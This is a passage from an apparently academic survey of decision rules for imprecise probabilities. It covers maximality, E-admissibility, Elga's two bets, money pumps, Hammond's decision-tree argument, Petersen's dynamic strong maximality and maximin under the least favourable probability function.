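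Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility. It lets an option do better than different rivals on different probability functions, as long as those functions are close enough together. The person using the rule decides how close they must be. The payment of 0.45 in the earlier problem is not E-admissible, but it matches the bet on X when p(X) is 0.45 and the bet against X when p(X) is 0.55, a gap of only 0.1. In Thornley's example the corresponding values are 0.01 and 0.99. Someone could therefore reasonably set a limit that permits the payment but rules out saving the one life.

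### Thornley's rule for choosing

Thornley thinks that saving one life is wrong even without a coin, at least if only consequences matter. On any function where one of the bets is worse than saving one life, it is worse by less than one life, while the other bet is better by more than 98 lives. Thornley proposes a rule that forbids choosing an option that is best on no function in the credal set and permits choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one function. No rival can beat a uniquely best option on every function, because every other option, and every lottery that might lead to another option, does worse on the function where the uniquely best option is best.

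A person can follow the rule by asking what probabilities they would give if forced to name some, then choosing the option that is best on those probabilities. Thornley concluded that this takes people with imprecise probabilities almost back to ordinary expected value maximization, but later conceded that "almost" might be an overstatement. Someone who follows Thornley's rule can use different probability functions for different decisions, which a precise maximizer cannot do.

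The theorem doesn't fully support the rule, because it shows that a lottery is better than saving one life but not that either bet is. Someone who switches from saving one life to the bet on X halves the expected number of lives saved on one of their own functions. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, raises a related concern in comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, calling this kind of optimality "a very thin form of support". For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be uniquely best on one function and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton wouldn't let such support override other plausible moral views, and Thornley accepts that those views can make an option permissible overall even if it is best on no function.

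It can also be hard to tell whether any probability function in the credal set makes an option best. Thornley's example is giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Reflection is unlikely to convince anyone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. But one reader replied that the three amounts might tie, which would make $5 jointly best. A convex credal set makes a tie quite likely. Suppose every extra cent has the same expected effect, and some functions favour giving more while others favour giving less. Then some average of these functions makes all the amounts equally good, and no lottery between $4.99 and $5.01 beats $5 on every function.

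Even if a better lottery exists, the person may not know which one it is, because in a real decision it might divide its chances among a huge number of actions. Thornley compares this to the case of someone who remembers that a third option is better than B but can't remember which. Choosing B still seems wrong, even though nobody has shown that A, the remaining option, is better than B.

The opposing view is that only options a person can choose should count against B. If they have time to look for the better option, looking for it is also an option, and it may beat B on every function if they expect to succeed. If they have no time, they are in much the same position as someone without a coin. They know B could be improved on, but this gives them no reason to think A is the improvement.

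### Preferring a coin toss to what it leads to

Clifton also doubts that someone with imprecise probabilities has to prefer the coin toss to saving one life. The person prefers neither bet to saving one life and knows that the toss will give them one of the bets, so any preference for the toss will disappear once the coin lands. Clifton is inclined to think that nobody should have to prefer a lottery over two options to a third option if they prefer neither of the two to the third.

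Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, defends a similar principle called negative dominance. If a person prefers one lottery to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose a consumer has no preference between their present holdings and a trade that gains four apples and loses two oranges, or one that gains four oranges and loses two apples. A coin toss between the trades gains one apple and one orange on average, which they would certainly like. But the toss always results in one of the two trades, and they prefer neither to what they have.

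Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which is better. In one example, a lottery has four equally likely results: gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges. If the consumer values each fruit at its average, this lottery is worth the same as their present holdings. A second lottery adds four oranges to the result that loses apples and four apples to the result that loses oranges. Independence implies that the second lottery is better than the present holdings.

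We can group the four results into two pairs. In one pair, the consumer always gains four oranges and loses an average of two apples, while in the other they always gain four apples and lose an average of two oranges. By independence again, the lottery is equivalent to a coin toss between the two trades. The consumer must therefore prefer the toss to their present holdings, although they prefer neither trade to those holdings.

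If we replace apples with utility when X is true and oranges with utility when X is false, the trades become bets much like Thornley's. Expected utility satisfies independence on each probability function, so a preference that requires higher expected utility on all of them does too. The toss between the bets is then preferred, although neither bet is.

Clifton's objection needs a stronger principle than negative dominance as Lederman states it, one that treats the bets themselves as the outcomes of Thornley's coin toss. The final outcomes of the toss are that 100 people are saved or that nobody is. Saving 100 is better than saving one, so a preference for the toss is consistent with Lederman's principle.

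Howard Raiffa's 1961 argument counts against the stronger principle. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion and doesn't look at it. Tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to guess gives them an even chance of being right, whatever colour the ball is. Similarly, the coin toss gives an even chance of saving 100 people whether X is true or false. If the person can commit to the result, this seems a better reason to choose the toss than the later loss of preference is to refuse it. Maximality at least never requires them to abandon the plan, because after the coin lands it still permits the bet the coin selected.

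Thornley offers a different counterexample to Clifton's principle. Someone who can help either Amy or Bobby may have no preference about which one to help, yet still prefer to toss a coin because that is fairer. But the toss adds a value, fairness, that is missing from the choice between the bets.

Thornley also admits that lotteries can lead to stranger preferences. Suppose another option gives an even chance of saving one person. It is worth 0.5 on every function, so it is worse than saving one life for certain. A lottery with a 98% chance of this option and a 1% chance of each bet on 100 lives is worth 0.98 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.49 on every function. Maximality therefore requires a person to prefer the lottery to saving one life, although it will almost certainly give them something worse. A precise maximizer with a probability of 0.5 for X would also prefer the lottery, but would prefer each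 bet to saving one life as well.

An example from ethics gives some support for rejecting negative dominance altogether. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) consider two people who could each become an artist or a banker, where neither life is better than the other. Under one plan, a coin toss determines who becomes the artist and who becomes the banker. Under another, both become artists if the coin lands heads and both become bankers if it lands tails, and the artist's life is slightly better than under the first plan. Each person has better prospects under the second plan, so it seems better overall. Yet no possible result of the second plan is better than any possible result of the first.

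Tarsney and colleagues mainly use this conflict to argue that no lives are incomparable. But they think people who believe in incomparability would most naturally give up negative dominance, especially if they regard incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Each function in a credal set gives such a ranking. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle for these people, on which one lottery can be better than another only if, on every complete ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, though the outcomes can differ between rankings.

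The coin toss satisfies this weaker principle even if we treat the bets as its outcomes, because on every function at least one of the bets is worth 50 or more. It is therefore determinate that one of the bets is better than saving one life, but indeterminate which. This answers Clifton, but it is awkward for maximality, because the same fact is E-admissibility's reason for rejecting the one life when there is no coin. A defender of maximality has to explain why the fact matters only when a coin is available. One possible explanation is that the person can't act on the fact without a coin, because it doesn't determine which bet to take.

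### Enlarging the credal set

Clifton has suggested another way to avoid preferring the toss, which is to add functions to the credal set until the person's present judgments match those they expect to have after the coin lands. On one added function, X has a probability of 0.005 if the coin lands heads and 0.995 if it lands tails. If heads selects the bet on X and tails selects the bet against it, the coin almost always selects the losing bet. The toss is worth only 0.5 on this function, so it no longer beats saving one life on every function, and maximality again permits saving the one life.

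Thornley objects that the added function doesn't represent anything the person might come to believe. Reflecting on their evidence would never convince them that an ordinary coin tends to land on the wrong side. Clifton answers that the added functions needn't represent beliefs and can instead describe how the person is willing to choose. But then the credal set no longer explains why those choices are reasonable, and Clifton worries that enlarging the set could introduce too much imprecision.

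The enlargement also has to cover every coin, die and random number generator the person could use. If every function treats a second coin as unrelated to X, choosing between the bets by tossing that coin is again worth 50 on every function. Even on the added function, X has an overall probability of 0.5, so either bet taken outright is worth 50. Saving one life is therefore still not the best option on any function in the enlarged set, and E-admissibility still rejects it.

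## Does maximality lead to dominated sequences of choices?

Maximality permits dominated sequences of choices if a person applies it to each choice separately, but not if they apply it to whole policies. A sequence is dominated if another available sequence would have left the person better off in every state. Critics object that following a policy requires letting past choices constrain present ones, which they think a rational person would not do.

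### Elga's two bets

The best-known example comes from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). A person is offered two bets in quick succession on a proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. On the first bet, they lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, they win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H in between. Their credal set gives H probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8.

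| Bets accepted | Gain if H | Gain if not H | Expected gain at p(H) = 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the bet against H | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Only the bet on H | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet, considered alone, has a positive expected gain on some probability functions in the set and a negative one on others, so maximality permits refusing it. But a person who refuses both bets gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed them $5.

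Nobody with a precise probability for H would refuse both bets, because the bet against H has a positive expected gain if p(H) is below 0.6, and the bet on H has one if p(H) is above 0.4. Taking both isn't always best, since someone nearly certain of H does better with the bet on H alone. Elga's premise is therefore only that a rational person accepts at least one of the bets. Elga then argues that no good decision rule for imprecise probabilities meets this requirement.

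Levi's and Walley's rules fail to meet this requirement because they permit refusing both bets. Levi accepted this consequence in a similar case, arguing that nothing obliges a person to use the same probability function for two different decisions. Elga finds this implausible but offers no further argument. He only asks the reader to imagine such a person vividly.

A stricter rule would tell the person to bet according to the midpoint of their range, 0.45, and so to accept both bets. But they would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability, Elga argues, it is hard to see how it could justify an exact price. Elga later noted an error in the paper's account of this rule, which Moss had pointed out. People who follow the rule don't always bet as a precise person would. Suppose someone has no idea what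 proportions of the marbles in an urn are red, yellow and blue. The midpoint for each colour is 0.5, so they would pay up to 1.5 in total for three bets of which exactly one will pay 1.

Another proposal is that acting narrows a person's credal set. Someone who refuses the bet against H would discard every probability function on which refusing was a mistake. This leaves probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, on which the bet on H is clearly worth taking. Elga objects that a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would then become confident of rain by putting on the poncho. The objection is good, because the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather, but it doesn't apply to someone who coordinates their choices without changing their beliefs.

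### Trading A+ for B and B for A

The same weakness can lead to a loss instead of a missed gain. In the earlier example, A is a bet on X, B is a bet against X, A+ pays 0.05 more than A in both states, and p(X) ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a person holds A+. Someone offers them B in exchange, and then offers them A in exchange for B. Maximality permits both trades because B is not comparable with A+ or A. A person who makes both trades ends up with A and is 0.05 worse off whether or not X occurs.

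This is a money pump for incomplete preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang and classifies it as non-forcing, because nothing requires the person to make every trade. They could keep A+, or make the first trade and then keep B. Gustafsson concedes that this makes it an unreliable way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may only end up swapping B for A+.

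In both examples, each choice is best on some function in the credal set, but no function makes the whole sequence best.

### Drawing the menu at random

A choice function specifies choices from many menus, but a person who faces only one of them can't lose by combining choices. To test a choice function for dominance, we can turn it into a policy by drawing the menu at random. Suppose a fair coin, unconnected with X, determines whether the person chooses from {A+, B} or {A, B}. If the person applies maximality only after seeing the menu, it permits all four possible policies. The table gives each policy's utility in each state, averaged over the coin toss.

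| Choice from {A+, B} | Choice from {A, B} | If X | If not X | Best when p(X) is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | 1.025 | 0.025 | 0.5 or more |
| A+ | B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.475 to 0.5 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 0.475 or less |
| B | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |

The policy of picking B from {A+, B} and A from {A, B} yields an average of 0.5 in both states, since B yields 0 and A yields 1 if X occurs, and the reverse if it doesn't. Picking A+ from the first menu and B from the second yields an average of (1.05 + 0)/2 = 0.525 if X occurs and (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525 if it doesn't, which is better by 0.025 in both states. Both policies give the person an even chance of a bet on X or a bet against X, but the second adds 0.05 to the bet on X.

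The comparison depends on averaging over the coin toss. If the result of the toss is part of the state, neither policy dominates the other. For instance, if the coin selects {A+, B} and X doesn't occur, the person who picks B gets 1 and the person who picks A+ gets 0.05.

Philosophers disagree about whether the average should count. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses such cases, known as opaque sweetening. Statewise maximality permits a person not to disprefer a gamble that is certain not to end in an outcome they disprefer. Stochastic dominance requires them to prefer a gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes. The paper defends stochastic dominance. Someone who shares Clifton's doubts about preferring a coin toss to its possible results could defend statewise maximality instead. But a person who compares gambles by their expected utility on every probability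 function in a credal set has already accepted averages over a fair coin, so they must prefer the better policy.

The example also works without the coin. If the person faces both menus in turn and keeps what they choose from each, picking B and then A yields a total of 1 in both states, while picking A+ and then B yields 1.05. Now the first pair of choices is certain to leave them 0.05 worse off than the second, just as refusing both of Elga's bets is certain to leave someone worse off than accepting both.

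### Applying maximality to whole policies

The remedy is to treat each complete policy as an option and apply maximality to the menu of policies.

This excludes all of the failures above. In Elga's problem, accepting both bets is worth 5 under every probability function and refusing both is worth 0, so maximality forbids refusing both. It still permits the other three policies, since accepting only the bet against H is best if p(H) is at most 0.4, accepting both is best from 0.4 to 0.6, and accepting only the bet on H is best from 0.6 upwards. In the money pump, the person may keep A+ or finish with B, but may not finish with A. When a coin selects the menu, they may follow any policy except the one that picks B from {A+, B} and A from {A, B}.

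Maximality never permits a policy if another available policy does better in every state, because the better policy has higher expected utility on every probability function, whatever the credal set.

Maximality and E-admissibility provably coincide if the person may also choose lotteries over policies and their credal set is convex and closed. The permitted policies are then exactly those that maximize expected utility on at least one function in the set. Each is therefore a Bayes policy, which a precise maximizer using one of those functions might follow.

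This affects one half of the critics' dilemma about equivalence, the claim that the complete class theorem shows any maximality rule to be defective if it isn't equivalent to a precise one. The rules do differ as choice functions, but under these conditions, any policy maximality permits is also permitted by at least one precise maximizer. So the difference between the rules doesn't show that someone who follows maximality will choose badly.

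The other half of the dilemma was that if the rules are equivalent, a credal set is only a clumsier way to describe a precise maximizer. This is partly right about behaviour, because an observer who sees a single policy carried out can always find a probability function that fits it. But someone with a credal set may use different functions for different problems, while a precise maximizer uses the same one for all of them.

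This freedom shrinks as the problem grows. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a person chooses between a bet on X and a sure 0.45, or between the same bet and a sure 0.55. Each choice is permissible by itself. But if the person would take the 0.45 and turn down the 0.55, they average 0.725 if X occurs and 0.225 if it doesn't. Taking the bet over the 0.45 and the 0.55 over the bet would average 0.775 and 0.275.

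The same reasoning applies to any number of possible payments drawn with equal chances. Every permitted policy has a cut-off, above which the person takes the payment and below which they take the bet. This cut-off is in effect a single price for the bet on X, like that of de Finetti's bettor. Maximality requires a cut-off but allows any from about 0.4 to 0.6. So a person who plans for every choice they might face will act on something like a single probability, even if nothing in their evidence favours that one.

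### Rules for deciding along the way

Few people can write out a complete policy before making their first choice. Elliott Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* recommends the simpler policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. In the money pump, someone who gives up A+ for B must then keep B rather than trade it for A, because A is worse than A+. Keeping B doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't prefer A to B.

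Thornley proves that the policy never requires choosing against a preference, provided that the person's strict preferences are transitive, they know what offers are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose the policy did require this. The person has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, but C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Then everything available after turning down A was worse than A, and a person with foresight would not have turned A down.

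The essay argues that if the person lacks this foresight, we can blame their loss on ignorance rather than their preferences. That seems too generous to incomplete preferences, because a precise maximizer avoids these losses without any foresight. Someone with a precise probability of 0.48 for X picks A+ over B and B over A, even if they don't know that the two choices are connected and don't remember what they turned down.

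Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the same idea into a general rule called dynamic strong maximality. It builds on strong maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley (not the Bradley discussed so far) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong maximality first eliminates every option that is worse than some other option, then any remaining option that the person regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one.

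The second step changes nothing for someone whose preferences come from a credal set, because if two options have equal expected utility on every probability function in the set, whatever beats one of them on every function also beats the other. The step matters for people whose preferences aren't transitive. Richard Bradley's rule requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids a cycle of preferences in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next.

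Dynamic strong maximality permits a plan at a given point if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available and no other acceptable plan was better than it at an earlier point. The second condition only breaks ties between plans that the person's present preferences allow. For example, after trading A+ for B, the person finds both B and A acceptable, but the rule excludes A because they could earlier have had A+.

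Petersen distinguishes a person whose preferences force them into a sure loss from one whose preferences merely permit a sure loss or a missed gain. People with Suzumura consistent preferences who use strong maximality avoid the first even if they never look ahead, at least when no chance events are involved. Dynamic strong maximality also protects them from the second. Petersen proves this for three ways of making a series of choices:

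- **Naive choice:** at each point, the person starts on whichever plan now looks acceptable. The rule then leads only to outcomes that were acceptable at the start. With chance events, the proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the person plans to do afterwards.
- **Sophisticated choice:** the person works backwards, predicting their later choices and taking them into account. Strong maximality alone can still permit a dominated result here, but dynamic strong maximality can't. This proof doesn't need the restriction on probabilities.
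- **Resolute choice:** the person selects a plan at the start and carries it out whatever they later prefer. Protection follows immediately, because they never start on a dominated plan.

Applying these proofs to credal sets takes some care, because Petersen works with precise beliefs and the gaps in preference come from the person's values. The difference matters little for the money pump or Elga's bets, where nobody learns anything about X or H. We can treat the bets as outcomes that the person can't fully rank, so Petersen's results for choices without chance events apply. But the results for chance events also assume that preferences between plans stay the same as the person moves through the problem. New evidence can undermine this assumption by changing every function in a credal set at once, which is how someone with imprecise probabilities can come to want to pay to avoid free information.

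### Does the rule amount to "look like an expected utility maximizer"?

Critics complain that such a rule permits any choices, as long as together they look like those of an expected utility maximizer. They therefore see no reason not to maximize expected utility from the start.

John Wentworth raises a version of this complaint in comments on Petersen's essay. The essay replies to *Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth and David Lorell argued that no utility function can represent preferences with gaps like those between A, A+ and B, and that agents with such gaps follow dominated strategies. Wentworth's comment suggests that a person who follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if they had the complete preferences that fit it, so the gaps in their preferences would disappear at the first step.

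Petersen answers that what someone picks doesn't show what else they would have been willing to pick. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it was willing to go either way. Similarly, a person who picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B might pick A+ from the same menu another time. Nor does their choice show that they are indifferent between A+ and B, since they might still pick A+ over a slightly improved B.

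Petersen is right about the person's preferences, but Wentworth's point still holds for choices within a single planned problem, as the cut-off in the example of two sure payments shows. The incomplete preferences affect choices mainly when the person faces a problem their plan didn't cover.

Petersen also considers offers that a person didn't foresee. Suppose someone picks B from {A+, B}, expecting no further choices, and is then offered A in exchange for B. To avoid ending up with something worse than the A+ they turned down, they have to keep B, although they don't prefer it to A. Repeated surprises could make them act as if they had more and more preferences, but Petersen proves a limit to this. If options fall into classes such that a person can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then they can always choose among at least as many options as there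 are classes.

However, that proof assumes that comparability is transitive, and for credal sets it isn't. A sure payment of 0.3 is worse than both A and B on every function, so the person can compare it with each of them but can't compare A with B. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't directly apply to credal sets. Another of the results doesn't need the assumption: if an unexpected choice adds no new outcomes, the choice between the outcomes that were acceptable at the start stays open.

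Another problem with the complaint is that the rule lets a person choose between the permitted policies on other grounds, such as caution. In Elga's problem, a cautious person can accept both bets for a sure $5 without believing that p(H) is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The most general argument that behaviour must reveal complete preferences comes from Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. Hammond considers rules that specify the acceptable choices at every point of every finite decision tree, which is a diagram of the choices and chance events a person might face. The rules must satisfy two conditions:

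- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- **Consistency:** what is acceptable at a point in a tree is the same as if the rest of the tree were a separate problem.

Any rule that meets both conditions in all such trees must choose as if it had a complete and transitive ranking of the consequences. If small changes in probabilities also never make an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable, the rule must maximize expected utility. Hammond later derived completeness, transitivity and independence from a similar requirement to avoid predictably regrettable consequences.

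The conflict with maximality appears in a tree with two choices. The person may take A+ or go on to a choice between A and B. If the person had to pick directly from A, A+ and B, maximality would permit A+ and B but not A. By consequentialism, the same must hold in the tree. So going on must be acceptable, because it is the only way to get B. But maximality permits both options in the remaining choice between A and B. By consistency, A is then acceptable in the tree, which contradicts the earlier result that it is not.

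A precise maximizer never faces this contradiction. If they permit both A and B from {A, B}, they must be indifferent between them, so they prefer A+ to both and would never turn it down. Someone with a gap between A and B must give up one of Hammond's conditions. If they apply maximality separately to each choice, they give up consequentialism, because they may end up with A in the tree but not in a direct choice. If they apply it to policies, they give up consistency, because A is permissible in a separate choice between A and B but not after they have turned down A+.

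Hammond's theorem shows that incomplete preferences have a drawback, but not whether it is serious enough to reject them. The consistency condition assumes that only what lies ahead matters to a choice, and this is the main point in dispute.

### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

Gustafsson tries to show that incomplete preferences can require a loss as well as permit one. The argument relies on decision-tree separability, a principle close to Hammond's consistency. According to separability, whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the person can no longer reach.

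Gustafsson first considers the person who can trade A+ for B and then B for A. Making both trades is irrational, because the person ends up with A, which is worse than A+. Gustafsson argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, then some choice in it must be irrational, as long as the person's beliefs and preferences are in order. By separability, the second trade isn't irrational, since A+ is no longer available and the person doesn't prefer B to A. So the first trade must be irrational. Its rationality can't depend on what the person does next, so it is irrational even if they then keep B. It follows that people with gaps in their preferences shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave them with a worse version of it, unless the later choice is sure to offer something better.

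This caution defeats the original money pump but makes the person vulnerable to another one. Suppose they hold A and know that they will get the following offers, each of which ends the series if they accept it:

1. They can pay 0.05 to keep A.
2. If they refuse, they can pay 0.10 to keep A.
3. If they refuse that too, they can have B for nothing.
4. If they refuse again, they can either keep A for nothing or pay 0.05 for B.

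We can work out what a cautious person does by starting at the end. At the last step, they may choose either A or B minus 0.05, since they can't compare the two. At the third step, they take B, because refusing might leave them with B minus 0.05 and can't lead to anything better than B. At the second step, the choice is effectively between A minus 0.10 and B, and they may choose either. At the first step, they pay 0.05 and end up with A minus 0.05, because refusing might lead to A minus 0.10 and can't lead to anything they prefer to A minus 0.05. Yet if they had refused every trade, they would have had A without paying anything.

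Each step follows, and the person knows the whole scheme in advance. If the premises are true, this is a much stronger result than the non-forcing pump. But someone who applies maximality to policies avoids the pump. They compare all five results at the start and exclude A minus 0.05, A minus 0.10 and B minus 0.05, because A or B is available without the payment. They can then plan to take B at the third step, or to refuse every trade and keep A.

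Gustafsson acknowledges that planning would block the argument. If rationality requires a person to follow a plan they have adopted unless they prefer to abandon it, then choosing B minus 0.05 at the last step can be irrational, and the caution at earlier steps is unnecessary. The caution is also hard to defend for someone who is certain that they will keep B. They are in effect choosing between A+ and B, and it would be strange to forbid them to choose B. Gustafsson replies that the argument doesn't depend on what the person expects to do, so it applies to this person too. But the fact that it applies to them could equally be a reason to doubt one of its premises.

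### Being permitted to do worse

The case against maximality is weaker if it only permits dominated sequences of choices, because a person can then follow the rule and still avoid the loss. If maximality required such a sequence, the rule itself would be at fault, since nobody could follow it without taking the loss.

Maximin expected utility requires a person who considers each of Elga's bets in isolation to refuse both, whereas maximality only permits them to. Maximin requires this because the minimum expected gain is −5 for the bet against H and −7.5 for the bet on H. If the person applies maximin to policies instead, they will accept both bets, because a sure gain of 5 is the highest minimum.

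But this permission can lead to losses if the person has no other guidance. If they toss a coin whenever maximality permits two options, they will complete the money pump from A+ through B to A a quarter of the time. Over ten separate money pumps like this, they have about a 94% chance of losing something. A precise maximizer who breaks ties with a coin avoids these losses, because they are indifferent only between options with equal expected utility, and any improvement breaks the tie.

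How serious this is depends on whether permission is meant in the strong or the weak sense that Bradley distinguishes. In the strong sense, a rule that permits refusing both of Elga's bets endorses a foolish outcome. In the weak sense, a sequence of choices can pass maximality's test at every step and still fail another test. The examples show that applying maximality to one choice at a time isn't enough to guide a person safely through a series of choices, and most of its defenders could accept this.

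### Letting past choices constrain present ones

Elga considers adding a requirement to follow a plan and rejects it. In his example, Sally cares only about money and has a very imprecise probability for rain. In one situation, she has refused the bet against rain and is then offered the bet on rain. In another, the bet on rain is the only bet she is ever offered. Her beliefs about rain and what she stands to win or lose from then on are the same in both situations. But if she has to follow a plan, she must accept the bet in the first situation and may refuse it in the second. Elga argues that rationality can't impose different requirements on her when everything she cares about is the same.

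Sally could treat the two situations differently if she disliked breaking plans, but then she would care about something other than money. Elga thinks that without such a dislike, a rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Gustafsson similarly says that caring about options you no longer have is like honouring a sunk cost, which means letting money you can't recover influence what you do next.

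Some theorists would describe the outcomes more finely, so that "refusing the bet on rain after refusing the other bet" is a different outcome from simply refusing it. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) points out that if outcomes include everything a person cares about, the same outcome may not be able to occur at different points in a decision tree, and some of the decision problems used in money-pump arguments may then be impossible. But the essay suggests testing decision rules, as Elga does, on someone who cares only about money. A rule that fails for such a person is unlikely to be right in general, so describing the outcomes more finely doesn't help Sally.

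A better reply is that following the plan requires very little of Sally. Honouring a sunk cost is foolish because it leads people to choose what they now think is worse, like sitting through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. Sally doesn't think accepting the bet on rain is worse than refusing it. Her beliefs and desires don't settle the matter, so she needs some other way of deciding, and she loses nothing by consulting her plan. Some defenders of resolute choice hold that people should sometimes stick to a plan even when they would prefer to abandon it, but Sally's case doesn't require such a strong claim.

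Gustafsson answers that this doesn't make it irrational for Sally to abandon the plan. If she doesn't prefer following it to deviating from it, she seems free to do either. The point has some force, since having a good reason to use the plan as a tie-breaker doesn't mean she is required to. But the defender can say that a sensible person will consult the plan, without claiming that each deviation is irrational by itself.

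That raises the question of whether a sequence can be irrational even if none of its choices is. Gustafsson discusses a possible example by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a person is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts B above A+ and A+ above A, while the other puts A+ above A and A above B. Trading A+ for B is right on the first ranking, and trading B for A is right on the second, but making both trades exchanges A+ for A, which is wrong on both. The functions in a credal set produce rankings of this kind. Gustafsson replies that we never choose a whole sequence at once, so if only the sequence is irrational, the person has no reason at any given moment to stop. However, a person who has made a plan can consult it at each moment.

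Elga's own premise also depends on past options. After Sally has refused the bet against rain, refusing the bet on rain leaves her with nothing, while accepting it might gain her $15 or lose her $10. A defender of imprecision can accept that second refusal by itself. It looks foolish only because she could have guaranteed herself $5 earlier, and by then she can no more get the $5 than recover Gustafsson's sunk costs. A precise maximizer can accept both that refusing the two bets is irrational and that only future outcomes matter, since they never refuse both bets. Someone with a credal set has to give up one of these claims. Levi gives up the first and planners give up the second. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's conclusion, arguing that the assumptions behind it are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make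 reasonable sequences of decisions.

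## Do maximin and minimax regret choose as a precise maximizer would?

Maximin and minimax regret choose an option that some precise maximizer would choose, if the person can choose lotteries over the options and their credal set is convex and closed. But no single probability function fits all the preferences or choices that either rule produces. A person who applies maximin only after learning something can also behave in ways that no precise maximizer would, such as refusing both to buy and to sell an asset over a range of prices that carry no information about its value.

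### The exchange between DiGiovanni and Kaarel

In a 2024 discussion, Anthony DiGiovanni claimed that the complete class theorem doesn't rule out maximin or minimax regret, because we can represent both after the fact as precise maximization. On this account, maximin maximizes expected utility under the most pessimistic probability function in the credal set, and minimax regret maximizes it under the function that induces the most regret.

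A critic writing as Kaarel objected that different options have their largest regret on different functions, so no single function induces the most regret. In Kaarel's counterexample, one option is fine on every function in the set, and for each function another option is great on that function and disastrous on all the others. The rule selects the option that is fine everywhere, which is not best on any function in the set. A milder case is the sure payment of 0.45 that both rules choose in the earlier betting problem.

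DiGiovanni answered that the claim assumed a convex credal set and the use of lotteries. Under these assumptions, either the fine option in the counterexample is best on some average of the functions, or a lottery over the other options beats it. Kaarel accepted this and agreed that the chosen option is then best on some function in the set.

DiGiovanni thinks convexity is a reasonable assumption, because a person who can't say how far to trust one function over another would be oddly confident in rejecting every mixture of the two. This argument is plausible in many cases, but not in the case of the two medical experts, where averaging their functions links the weather to an allergy.

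### The least favourable function

Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a proof for maximin. Let M be the set of options and all lotteries over them, and let P be the credal set. For each function in P, find the highest expected utility that anything in M has on that function. The least favourable function is the one on which this highest value is lowest. According to the theorem,

max over m in M of [min over p in P of EU(m, p)] = min over p in P of [max over m in M of EU(m, p)].

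The left side is the most a person can guarantee by choosing a lottery, and the right side is the best they could do on the least favourable function. We write v for this common value, m\* for the maximin choice and p\* for the least favourable function.

- Since m\* guarantees v, EU(m\*, p) ≥ v for every p in P.
- Since nothing is worth more than v on the least favourable function, EU(m, p\*) ≤ v for every m in M.
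- So EU(m\*, p\*) is exactly v, and nothing in M has a higher expected utility on p\*.

The maximin choice therefore maximizes expected utility under p\*, a member of the person's credal set. If p\* gives every state positive probability, the choice is also admissible.

For example, suppose p(X) ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, a bet on X wins 100 and a bet against X wins only 50.

| Option | EU at p(X) = 0.1 | EU at 1/3 | EU at 0.9 | Lowest EU | Largest shortfall |
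|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 10 | 33.3 | 90 | 10 | 35 |
| Bet against X | 45 | 33.3 | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Lottery with a 1/3 chance of the bet on X | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Lottery with a 71% chance of the bet on X | 20.2 | 33.3 | 65.2 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

The least favourable function gives X a probability of 1/3, because at any other probability one of the bets is worth more than 33.3. Maximin chooses the lottery with a 1/3 chance of the bet on X. A precise maximizer who gives X a probability of 1/3 would be willing to choose this lottery too, but equally willing to choose either bet or any other lottery between them.

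Calling this function the "most pessimistic" is therefore misleading. It is the worst function for the menu as a whole, but the chosen lottery has the same value under every function. The description would fit better if p(X) ranged only from 0.5 to 0.9, because maximin would then choose the bet on X, and the least favourable function would be the one that makes X least likely.

The least favourable function also depends on the menu. If the bet against X also won 100, p\* would give X a probability of 0.5. So the person can't find one such function from their evidence about X and use it for every decision.

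### The argument for regret

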